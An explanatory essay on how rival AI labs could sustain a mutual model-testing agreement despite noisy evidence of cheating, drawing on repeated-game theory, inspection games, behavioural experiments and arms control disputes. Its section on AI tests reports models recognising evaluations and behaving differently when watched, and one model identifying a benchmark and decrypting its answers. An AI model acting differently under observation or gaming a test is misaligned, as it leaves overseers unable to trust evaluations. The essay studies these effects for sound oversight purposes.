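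Whether generosity or contrition works better also depends on the other players. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generous tit for tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors. Once they had adapted, contrite tit for tat restored cooperation even more effectively. The comparison covers errors in carrying out a choice, the kind that contrition can repair.

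### Win-stay, lose-shift

A third repair is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a lab repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. So it complies if both labs did the same thing last quarter and violates if they did different things.

The labs can return to compliance without knowing who was at fault. After A violates by accident, the labs have done different things, so both violate in the next quarter. They have then done the same thing, so both go back to complying. Perception errors take one quarter longer to clear, because B first violates alone, wrongly thinking A did, before both violate and then both comply.

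The weakness is that the violator pays so little. A gets 5 from its violation and 1 from the quarter of mutual violation, a total of 6. Two quarters of honest compliance would also have brought A 6, so B bears the whole cost of A's mistake. For very patient labs, win-stay, lose-shift deters deliberate cheating only if two quarters of R are worth more than T followed by P, which means

R > (T + P) / 2.

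Here both sides equal 3, so the strategy is on the borderline. Because the 5 comes first, any lab that discounts the future at all does slightly better by cheating. If the reward for cheating were 4 instead of 5, complying would be better for any lab with a δ above 0.5.

A hostile partner could do worse damage. If B violates every quarter, A alternates between complying and violating. B averages 3, as much as it would get from honest cooperation, while A averages 0.5. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a modified version, prudent Pavlov, which they show to be both stable and able to recover from either kind of error. (Pavlov is another name for win-stay, lose-shift.)

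### What people do when moves can go wrong

People who face random errors mostly choose none of these repairs. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at a Harvard laboratory. Complying cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, and 30 points were worth a dollar. After each round, the pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another. In most sessions, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one.

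When complying gave the partner only 3 points, theory allowed no cooperative equilibrium, and players complied 32% of the time. With larger benefits, compliance rose to between 49 and 61%. The researchers also varied the error rate while keeping the benefit at 8 points.

| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall compliance** | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| **Complied right after a partner's first violation** | 42% | 77% | 66% |
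| **Resumed compliance after cooperation broke down** | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Players were much more patient with violations when they knew that some were accidents. Many said afterward that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. This patience kept compliance about as high as it was without errors when the error rate was 1/16, but not when it was 1/8.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how well 20 strategies explained each player's choices. With a benefit of 8 points and an error rate of 1/8, the most common cooperative strategy was tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two violations in a row. About 20% of players used it, compared with 7% for ordinary tit for tat. Another 23% always violated. The researchers found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even though these payoffs made it an equilibrium. That strategy complies after a round of mutual violation,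 which they had suspected most people would find odd.

The researchers then simulated what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies people had used. Tit for two tats, which ignores a first violation, earned 29.7 points per game, slightly more than the 29.0 for tit for tat, which retaliates at once. The trigger strategy, which ends cooperation after one violation, earned 24.0, and constant violation earned 21.0.

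The advantage of cooperating shrinks when the benefit is smaller. With a benefit of 4 points, the patience needed to sustain cooperation under the trigger strategy is 0.5, the same as for the two labs. At that level, the highest-scoring strategy that people used was to stop cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds with a violation. It earned 9.0 points, against 8.7 for tit for tat and 8.5 for constant violation. With a benefit of 3 points, constant violation earned the most. Tolerating apparent violations is a good policy for partners who have much to gain from each other, but the experiment gives little support for it otherwise.

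FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, in 2016, which found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. But the players were anonymous, their games lasted about eight rounds, and they could not ask a partner whether a violation had been an accident. Two labs could ask each other and inspect logs together, which should settle many honest mistakes before anyone retaliates, although a lab that had cheated would also say it was an accident.

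### How leniency invites cheating

Some players in the experiment said they had complied at first and then violated, hoping that their partners would blame the computer. However, the estimates showed no clear sign of players who complied once and then always violated. Others said they had opened with a violation to take advantage of lenient partners. When the benefit was 3 points, about 14% of players opened with a violation and then followed tit for tat. Few did so when the benefit was larger, although opening with a violation could then have been profitable. With a benefit of 8 points, the most profitable strategy in the simulations was to violate in the first round and then follow tit for two tats, but it beat the best strategy that people used by only 0.2%. With a benefit of 4 points, the best exploitative strategy had an advantage of about 5%.

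The gains from exploiting a forgiving rule can be much larger over a long partnership. Suppose A follows tit for two tats and B works this out. B can violate every other quarter, and A will never retaliate because it never sees two violations in a row. B alternates between 5 and 3, averaging 4, while A alternates between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. In cross-testing, B might supply a doctored model one quarter, blame a configuration error, comply fully the next quarter, and then repeat the pattern. Generous tit for tat is harder to exploit this way because B can't predict which violations A will overlook. A lab that prefers fixed rules needs to count violations over many quarters, so that a run of supposed accidents eventually looks suspicious.

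Leniency can also weaken the readiness to punish. In evolutionary models, as Boyd and Mathew explain, players who always comply can spread through a population that uses generous tit for tat, because they do well among partners who nearly always cooperate. Once they are common enough, cheats can move in and exploit them. Something similar could happen inside a lab. If A has forgiven every small breach for years and never found a serious one, its managers may decide that checking B's conduct is a waste of staff time and stop doing it. If B notices, it can violate the agreement every quarter and get 5 each time, while A gets 0.

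## How unclear evidence limits what punishment can deter

Tit for tat and its variants respond to what the other lab appears to have done. Often a lab has only indirect evidence, such as an odd set of test results. The quality of this evidence has two measures. The false alarm rate, α, is the chance that the evidence points to a violation in a quarter when both labs complied. The detection rate, β, is the chance that it points to a violation in a quarter when one of them did not comply.

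Suppose that α is 0.1, β is 0.5, and someone cheats in one quarter out of 20. Over 100 quarters the labs can expect about 12 alarms, nine or ten of them false. If the threat of punishment deters all cheating, every alarm is false.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this situation in cartels. The firms in a cartel restrict output to keep the price high, and each could profit by secretly producing more. They see the market price but not each other's output, and a low price can result from either cheating or weak demand. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, then restrict output again.

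No firm in the model ever cheats. Each firm can work out that cheating would be unprofitable for the others, so they all know that a low price came from weak demand. They still start a price war, because if they let low prices pass, any firm could produce more and the others would blame demand. It would then no longer be in any firm's interest to limit its output.

Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week. The cartel then has about one ten-week price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Economists had usually read such price wars as a sign that a cartel was collapsing, but in this model they sustain the cartel by deterring cheating. A testing agreement that lapses and restarts from time to time could be working in the same way.

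The model requires members to carry out a punishment they all know is undeserved, which is hard to do. Green and Porter show that no firm gains by ending a price war alone. But firms that could talk might agree to skip one, and two labs on good terms would be tempted to do the same. If they did so every time, the threat would no longer deter anyone.

### When the threat of breaking off deters cheating

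Suppose that labs A and B see the same signal at the end of each quarter and stop cooperating for good after the first bad one. Let V be the total value of complying while cooperation lasts, and let L = P / (1 − δ) be the value of mutual violation forever. Then

V = R + δ[(1 − α)V + αL].

Since L = P + δL, subtracting L from both sides gives the value of keeping the agreement alive:

V − L = (R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − α)).

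A lab that violates once gains T − R now and raises the chance of a break-off from α to β. The threat deters it if

T − R ≤ δ(β − α)(V − L),

which becomes

(T − R)(1 − δ(1 − α)) ≤ δ(β − α)(R − P).

With perfect evidence (α = 0 and β = 1), this reduces to the earlier threshold, δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). In the running example, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the condition simplifies to

δ(1 + β − 2α) ≥ 1.

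At α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the labs need a δ of at least 0.77 to sustain cooperation, up from 0.5 with perfect evidence. If β falls to 0.2, a violation raises the chance of an alarm only from 10% to 20%, and even extremely patient labs would cheat because no δ below 1 is enough.

In general, the ratio β/α must be greater than (T − P) / (R − P), which is 2 in the example. Raising T, the reward for cheating, from 5 to 9 raises the required ratio to 4. Evidence with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5 has a ratio of 5, so it can still deter cheating, but only if δ is at least 0.97.

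Permanent break-off is also expensive for honest labs. With α = 0.1, an agreement that nobody violates has only a 12% chance of lasting five years. At δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, its average value per quarter is

1 + (0.1 × 2) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.05,

so false alarms destroy almost half of what the labs gain by cooperating.

### Suspending cooperation instead of ending it

The labs can keep more of that gain by suspending cooperation for k quarters after a bad signal and then resuming it. A suspension costs only a fraction 1 − δᵏ of what a permanent end would cost, and the condition in the running example becomes

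δ(1 − δᵏ)(β − 2α) ≥ 1 − δ.

At δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.1. A four-quarter suspension gives 0.093 on the left, which is too little to deter cheating. A five-quarter suspension gives 0.111, which is enough, and it raises the average value from 2.05 to 2.46. The labs still spend about a third of their time suspended, even though neither cheats.

Adjusting the length of the suspension can't improve on this by much. To deter a gain of 2 when a violation raises the chance of punishment by 0.4, the punishment must cost at least 2 / 0.4 = 5. Honest labs bear that cost after one quarter in ten, so they lose at least 0.5 per quarter. The most they can average is

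R − α(T − R) / (β − α) = 2.5.

This limit does not depend on δ, so more patience would not raise it. Better evidence would raise it to 2.78 if α were halved to 0.05, but only to 2.71 if β rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

The limit applies when the punishment hurts both labs equally. Green and Porter's firms could not identify a suspect, but evidence about A's model points to A. If A then had to give B something of value, such as extra testing time, B would gain some of what A lost, so false alarms would cause a smaller combined loss.

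### Where to set the alarm

A lab that demands very strong evidence before raising an alarm will rarely accuse an honest partner, but it will miss many violations. Accepting weaker evidence would catch more violations but also lead to more false accusations. The theory of inspection games, which grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s, deals with this choice. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspected party can choose how to break the rules with the test in mind.

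Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, models an inspector and a state that has signed an arms treaty. False alarms harm both. If the inspector can choose each time whether to check, the state cheats occasionally in equilibrium. An inspector who was sure of compliance would stop checking, because checks could only produce false alarms, and the state would then start to cheat. Suppose a check has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm when the state complies and a 50% chance of missing a violation when it cheats. If catching a violation spares the inspector ten times as much harm as a false alarm causes, the state cheats about 2% of the time.

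The inspector can deter cheating by committing to check every time and announcing in advance the false alarm rate, α, that it will accept. The best α is the lowest at which the state no longer gains by cheating, and the state then complies. The announcement has to be credible, since the inspector will later be tempted to skip checks to save effort.

For the two labs, suppose that the evidence is a suspicion score that varies along a bell curve, and that a violation shifts the curve up by 1.28 standard deviations. At δ = 0.9, different alarm thresholds give these results:

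| α | β | Shortest suspension that deters | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | 0.67 | 6 quarters | 2.08 |
| **0.10** | 0.50 | 5 quarters | 2.46 |
| **0.05** | 0.36 | 6 quarters | 2.65 |
| **0.01** | 0.15 | 20 quarters | 2.85 |
| **0.005** | 0.10 | None, even permanent | 1.00 |

Rare alarms with severe consequences work best, unless the alarms are so rare that deterrence fails. But a five-year suspension is hard to believe, because both labs would want to end it early. They would also know α and β only roughly. Setting the threshold slightly too high can destroy the whole agreement, while setting it slightly too low does little harm, so the row with α = 0.05 looks like a safer target than the one with α = 0.01.

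### Waiting for evidence to accumulate

Labs can also improve their evidence by waiting. Suppose they review three quarters at a time and break off only if at least two of the signals were bad. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls from 10% to 2.8% per review, while a lab that violates in all three quarters still faces a 50% chance of an alarm. But a lab that violates only once faces just a 10% chance. At δ = 0.9, the threat of a permanent break-off then deters steady cheating but not a single violation. And after two quarters without a bad signal, a lab can cheat in the third without risking a break-off, because one bad signal is not enough to trigger it.

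*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) analyzes rules of this kind. In its model, the players agree to choose among actions with certain probabilities, as two labs might agree to test a random fifth of each other's releases. Everyone sees which actions the others took but not the probabilities behind them. The players test statistically whether the record fits the agreement, and switch permanently to punishment once the evidence against someone is strong enough.

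Their first method limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, however long the game lasts. A simple version for the two labs would keep a score that starts at 1. Each bad signal multiplies it by β/α = 5, and each clean one by (1 − β)/(1 − α) = 5/9. If both labs comply, the expected score stays at 1. Punishing only when the score reaches 20 then keeps the chance of ever punishing an honest lab to at most 1 in 20. The rule of breaking off after the first bad signal is certain to punish an honest lab eventually.

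Slower punishment requires more patience. Capitaine and colleagues prove that cooperation holds, approximately, if players are patient enough relative to the expected time to detection, τ. With the two labs' payoffs and a lifetime false alarm rate γ, their condition is

δ^τ ≥ (T − (1 − γ)R) / (T − P).

For γ = 0.05 the right side is about 0.54, so at δ = 0.9 the labs must expect to detect a steady violator within 5.9 quarters. The simple score takes about seven quarters, which is slightly too slow. Raising δ to 0.92 would make that fast enough.

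This first result covers only deviations that stay the same over time. After ten clean quarters, the simple score has fallen to 0.003, and it would take six bad signals in a row to reach 20. A lab could therefore build up a good record and then cheat for several quarters before the score got that high. The second method in *Test-then-Punish* divides the game into blocks and tests each one separately. This works against any pattern of cheating by sufficiently patient players, but it gives up the lifetime limit on false punishments.

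The proofs also assume a public record that shows every past action correctly, and rival labs have no such record. They could check whether a partner had tested a fifth of their releases, but not whether it had reported everything it found.

### When each lab sees different evidence

So far, both labs have seen the same signal, so they can begin and end a suspension together without either mistaking it for an attack. But most evidence in cross-testing is private. For example, if B's tests of A's model come back strangely clean, only B knows about it.

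Suppose B is sure that A means to comply and that A will retaliate at the first sign of a violation. B then receives a signal suggesting that A has cheated. B concludes that it is a false alarm, and A doesn't know B has seen it. If B retaliates, A will probably notice and strike back, so B does better to ignore the signal. But A can follow the same reasoning and realize that B would also ignore evidence of a real violation, so A can cheat safely.

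*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) explains that when each player's evidence about the other is private, any cooperation must involve some randomness. In one solution, each player has some chance of being a constant violator from the start, so a bad signal is informative about the partner. In another, each player responds to signals at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between complying and violating. A company seems unlikely to adopt either as a policy. A simpler remedy is to give both sides the same evidence, for example by having an independent body announce it.

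People did better than this theory would suggest. Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at New York University, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. One group saw their partner's moves exactly, while the other two saw signals that were right 90% of the time. In the public group, both players saw both signals, and in the private group, each player saw only the signal about their partner's move. The compliance and coordination figures below come from the last four games of each session.

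| | Exact | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall compliance** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| **Both players made the same choice** | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| **Complied again after complying and getting a bad signal** | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| **Estimated share using lenient strategies** | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Compliance was no lower with private signals than with exact information. The difference in compliance between public and private signals was not statistically significant over all rounds, but in the first round players with private signals complied significantly less often.

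Players with unclear evidence tended to tolerate a first bad signal. With private signals, the most common cooperative strategy, which about 20% of players used, was to keep a running count of good and bad signals and comply unless the bad ones outnumbered the good. This leniency was sensible, because two honest players with public signals would have kept only 37% of the value of cooperation if they had permanently stopped cooperating after any bad signal.

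The game was much easier than cross-testing is likely to be. A violation raised the chance of at least one bad signal from 19% to 91%. A player gained only 8 points by cheating and lost about 22 points a round if cooperation broke down, so with exact information a δ of 0.26 would have been enough to sustain cooperation. Players knew the error rate and saw the full history after each game. The experiment shows that people can cooperate on private evidence when that evidence is reliable and they gain little by cheating.

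### Why AI tests are weak evidence of cheating

A test result is useful evidence of a violation only if it is much more likely under a violation than under honest conduct. But many things besides cheating can change how a model behaves in a test.

A model may behave better in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that frontier models can often recognize tests. Suppose that B finds A's model well behaved and then hears from customers that it isn't. A may have supplied a doctored model, or the ordinary model may have noticed B's test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to take a shortcut. Adding one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate of shortcuts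 from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, but B could easily mistake a drop as large as the one in Fable 5.2 for evidence that A had doctored its model.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by two OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. B might therefore honestly report a fault that A's customers never see, and A might suspect B of inventing it.

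B can't simply correct for these effects, because nobody knows how large they are for a given model. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. Yet Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The forum user cheema, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), points out that Anthropic published little about how this changed the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A rival would have even less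 reason than that evaluator to trust such results.

When a model recognizes a rival lab's test, its own lab can also look as if it had trained on that test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified a web search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A suspiciously high score can therefore come from what the model did during the test, even if the lab never trained it on the questions.

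Results also depend on the tester's effort. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 1,000. A tester who runs 50 conversations, as many as the open-ended audits Anthropic ran on each model in 2025, has a 5% chance of seeing it, and one who runs 5,000 has a 99% chance. Now suppose customers discover this fault in A's model and B never reported it. If B ran only 50 conversations, it would have missed the fault 95% of the time even if it was honest, while a B that hides its findings would always stay silent. The ratio β/α is therefore about 1.05, far below the 2 that deterrence requires. B would have to run about 700 conversations for the ratio to reach 2, and A would have to know that B had run them.

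Versions of the same model can differ greatly too. Without the added line, Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. If A updates its product after B's test but before a customer complains, the test and the complaint may disagree even though A hid nothing. The tests' error rates also change as models improve. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones. Labs that measured α and β at the start of that period would soon have been using the wrong values.

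Waiting for more evidence does not solve these problems, because the errors are not independent. A model that recognizes B's tests this quarter will probably recognize them next quarter. If false alarms have the same cause every time, requiring two bad signals out of three leaves the chance of a false alarm at 10% instead of cutting it to 2.8%. A running score would keep rising until the partnership ended, even though the partner was honest.

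Records of the labs' actions avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on how a model behaves. A can count B's queries and look for signs of distillation. But if B tests thoroughly enough for a lack of reported problems to be informative, it will also send many queries, which may look like copying to A.

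## How arms control treaties dealt with unclear violations

Governments have argued over unclear evidence of cheating for much longer than AI labs have. Their disputes tend to go wrong because the rule is vague, the evidence is weak, the accuser has strong evidence that it won't disclose, or everyone recognizes the breach but fails to get it corrected. More inspections help a government that can't tell whether its rival cheated, but not one that already knows and has no good way to respond.

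### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against each other's missiles. Such defenses depend on large radars that take years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In July 1983, the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes the radar as 700 kilometers from the nearest border and pointing northeast across Siberia. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have exempted it from the rule.

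The treaty had set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately to discuss doubts about compliance. Each side could volunteer information, but nobody could rule on who was right. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the commission had been particularly active under President Jimmy Carter, but the first Reagan administration played down its role while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reported that the American representative told his Soviet counterpart at the commission that the radar violated the treaty. The newspaper had obtained a secret US report that judged the radar incapable of tracking space launches.

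After five years of argument, a review meeting in Geneva ended in 1988 with the Soviets still refusing to dismantle the radar. The United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until they did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The United States also threatened to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

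The Soviets tried handing the Krasnoyarsk radar station over to their Academy of Sciences. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the dispute had become a matter of "face", because the Americans were determined to extract an admission that the Soviets refused to give. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a State Department memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested an easier way to resolve the dispute. The Soviets could dismantle the radar and salvage some of their investment, while both governments issued a joint statement on the treaty.

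In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He defended the decision to dismantle it, saying it would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic weapons. Dismantling it would also entitle Moscow to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

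The Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear breach, and the excuse for it was weak. American intelligence found the radar before it was finished, and nobody disputed its location. The rule was vague only about how far inland the edge of the country extended. The Soviets had earlier built other radars up to 400 kilometers from the border, which was arguably still within that edge, and the United States had not objected. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that this silence encouraged Moscow to build further inland at Krasnoyarsk. The response took more than six years, but it worked, and the treaty stayed in force throughout.

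### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Obama administration began raising concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013. It publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in a 2014 compliance report, quoted in FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014).

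For years the United States gave the public few details about the Russian missile that it said violated the INF Treaty, presumably to protect its intelligence sources. It did not release the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Bodner (2017), in *Russia's Alleged Nuclear Missile Treaty Violation*, pointed out that vague allegations from anonymous officials were difficult to verify.

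The alleged method of cheating was also hard to prove. The treaty let each country test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) explains that, according to the United States, Russia had tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and to shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own. The alleged violation was using the same missile for both, so the United States had to show which missile had flown in each test.

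The United States gave Russia some of this evidence in private. At a December 2017 session of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, it revealed the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). Russia replied that its tests were legal and cited the exemption for fixed launchers. In January 2019, however, Russian officers displayed the missile, gave its range as 480 kilometers, and said that, apart from intercontinental missiles, no surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown beyond the treaty's limit. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a test within the limit would not have needed an exemption.

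Russia argued in turn that American missile defense launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles, and that American target missiles and armed drones also broke the treaty. Stefanovich (2020) notes that Russia first raised the drone issue in the early 2000s and kept its concerns at a technical level. Because each side was accusing the other, neither could concede anything without appearing to accept the other's account.

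A proposal published in The Moscow Times (2018) might have helped by letting American experts examine a 9M729 missile, including the size of its fuel tanks, while hiding anything unrelated to its range. Russia displayed the missile a year later, but the display relied on Russia's own figures. By then the United States had moved from negotiation to sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* warned that this could make the dispute worse. DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* (2018) reported that in late 2018 the United States shared its intelligence with its NATO allies, who endorsed the accusation, and gave Russia 60 days to comply. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

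Later events have strengthened the American case. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since late August, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). Analysts put the missile's range far above the treaty's limit. If the American accusation was right, the United States detected the violation but its response failed in two ways. It took five years to win its allies' open support, and its final penalty freed Russia to deploy the missile legally.

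### Visits to suspected biological weapons sites

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows countries to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes but not for weapons. Compliance therefore depends on purpose, which is hard to see because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The convention created no inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

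The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Western governments were suspicious but learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Soviet officials maintained that the suspect institutes did civilian and defensive work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites to settle the remaining doubts.

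British and American officials visited four Russian sites during two trips, in October 1993 and January 1994. A minister gave these dates to the UK Parliament in 1999 and listed no later visits. The minister declined to name the sites, citing the terms of the agreement. The three governments never agreed on how to extend the visits to military sites, which raised the most serious doubts, and the arrangement lapsed.

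For well over a decade, the accusers had only weak evidence, and the rule they accused the other side of breaking depended on the purpose of the work. Afterward, they knew a violation had occurred but could not establish that it had stopped. Visits to civilian sites could not settle this, because any surviving weapons work would probably have moved to the places visitors couldn't enter.

Later negotiators tried to add permanent procedures to the convention, including visits to randomly selected sites and rapid investigations of suspected weapons work. The United States pulled out of these talks in 2001, and the proposal never became law (Klotz 2019).

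### The inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much stronger remedy. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, can block a request only if three-quarters of its 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under Article IX, members should first try to settle doubts through consultation whenever possible, but they keep the right to demand an inspection.

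No member seems to have ever used this power. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to "establish a precedent" almost 25 years after the convention took effect.

One likely reason is that an inspection can miss a real violation. Inspectors may have to wait up to four and a half days after reaching the country before they can enter the site, which gives a guilty government time to move evidence. Suppose an accuser is 80% sure that a site was hiding weapons and that, if it was, inspectors would have a 30% chance of finding proof. A clean inspection should lower the accuser's confidence only to about 74%. But the accused government would say it had been cleared, and other governments might agree. Accusers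 also risk having their targets demand inspections in return.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. But President Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons, as Lawfare's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts. After an attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites without requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for one instead.

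In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to hold Syrian government forces responsible for chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organization's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on civilians. They restored those rights in July 2026, only after rebels had overthrown Assad, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

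The evidence against Sudan is weaker. Sudan's army denies using chlorine in 2024 and 2025 during the country's civil war. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes a report for which former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses. The officials found the accounts credible but could not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons. Experts consulted by The Washington Post about leaked documents said a firm conclusion would require access to sites and witnesses. A challenge inspection could provide some of that access, though two years after the attacks it might find little. Until May 2027, Sudan also has a seat on the Executive Council, which is examining the allegations.

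### Detecting a violation and responding to it

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé asked what a country should do after it detects a violation. These cases differ more in how countries responded to violations than in the quality of their inspections.

| | Main trouble | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Krasnoyarsk radar** | Clear breach | Before completion | Slow but successful |
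| **9M729 missile** | Undisclosed evidence | By 2013, if the accusation was right | Failed, and the treaty ended |
| **Soviet biological weapons** | Weak evidence of purpose | Very late, through a defector | Partial, with military sites closed |
| **Syrian chemical weapons** | Clear breach | Successful, but formal findings took years | Too weak to stop the attacks |
| **Sudan's alleged chlorine use** | Weak evidence | Unresolved | Accusers have left their strongest power unused |

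Better detection would have helped most with the Soviet biological program. But in Syria, further proof would probably have changed little, because Assad's government was fighting for survival and had Russia's protection in the UN Security Council. A weak response can also prolong uncertainty about a violation, because an accuser that sees no useful response has little reason to reveal its evidence or accept the diplomatic consequences of an inspection.

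### Do violations come from confusion or temptation?

Chayes and Chayes argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They assume that states tend to comply, though they admit that nobody can prove this. They expect compliance because negotiators write treaties to suit the countries that sign them, officials save effort by following an established rule, and governments feel some obligation to keep their word. They attribute most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, a government's lack of money or skill to do what it promised, or the time a large change takes. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, but Chayes and Chayes considered only one, the Krasnoyarsk radar, to be beyond reasonable dispute.

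They also argue that a treaty can survive some violations, much as police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. Their critics call this the managerial view. In this view, a suspected violation is a problem for the parties to solve together through better information, technical help and negotiation, and punishment is rarely useful because it is costly and may start a cycle of retaliation.

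Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that governments may keep their promises because they promise so little. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, high compliance doesn't show that punishment is unnecessary if governments avoid treaties that would need it.

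One measure of a treaty's depth is how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. The SALT agreements of the 1970s were shallow by this measure. The first froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing numbers, and the second still allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and therefore need stronger punishments. In an example with two countries that would otherwise charge 100% tariffs, the threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent one can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

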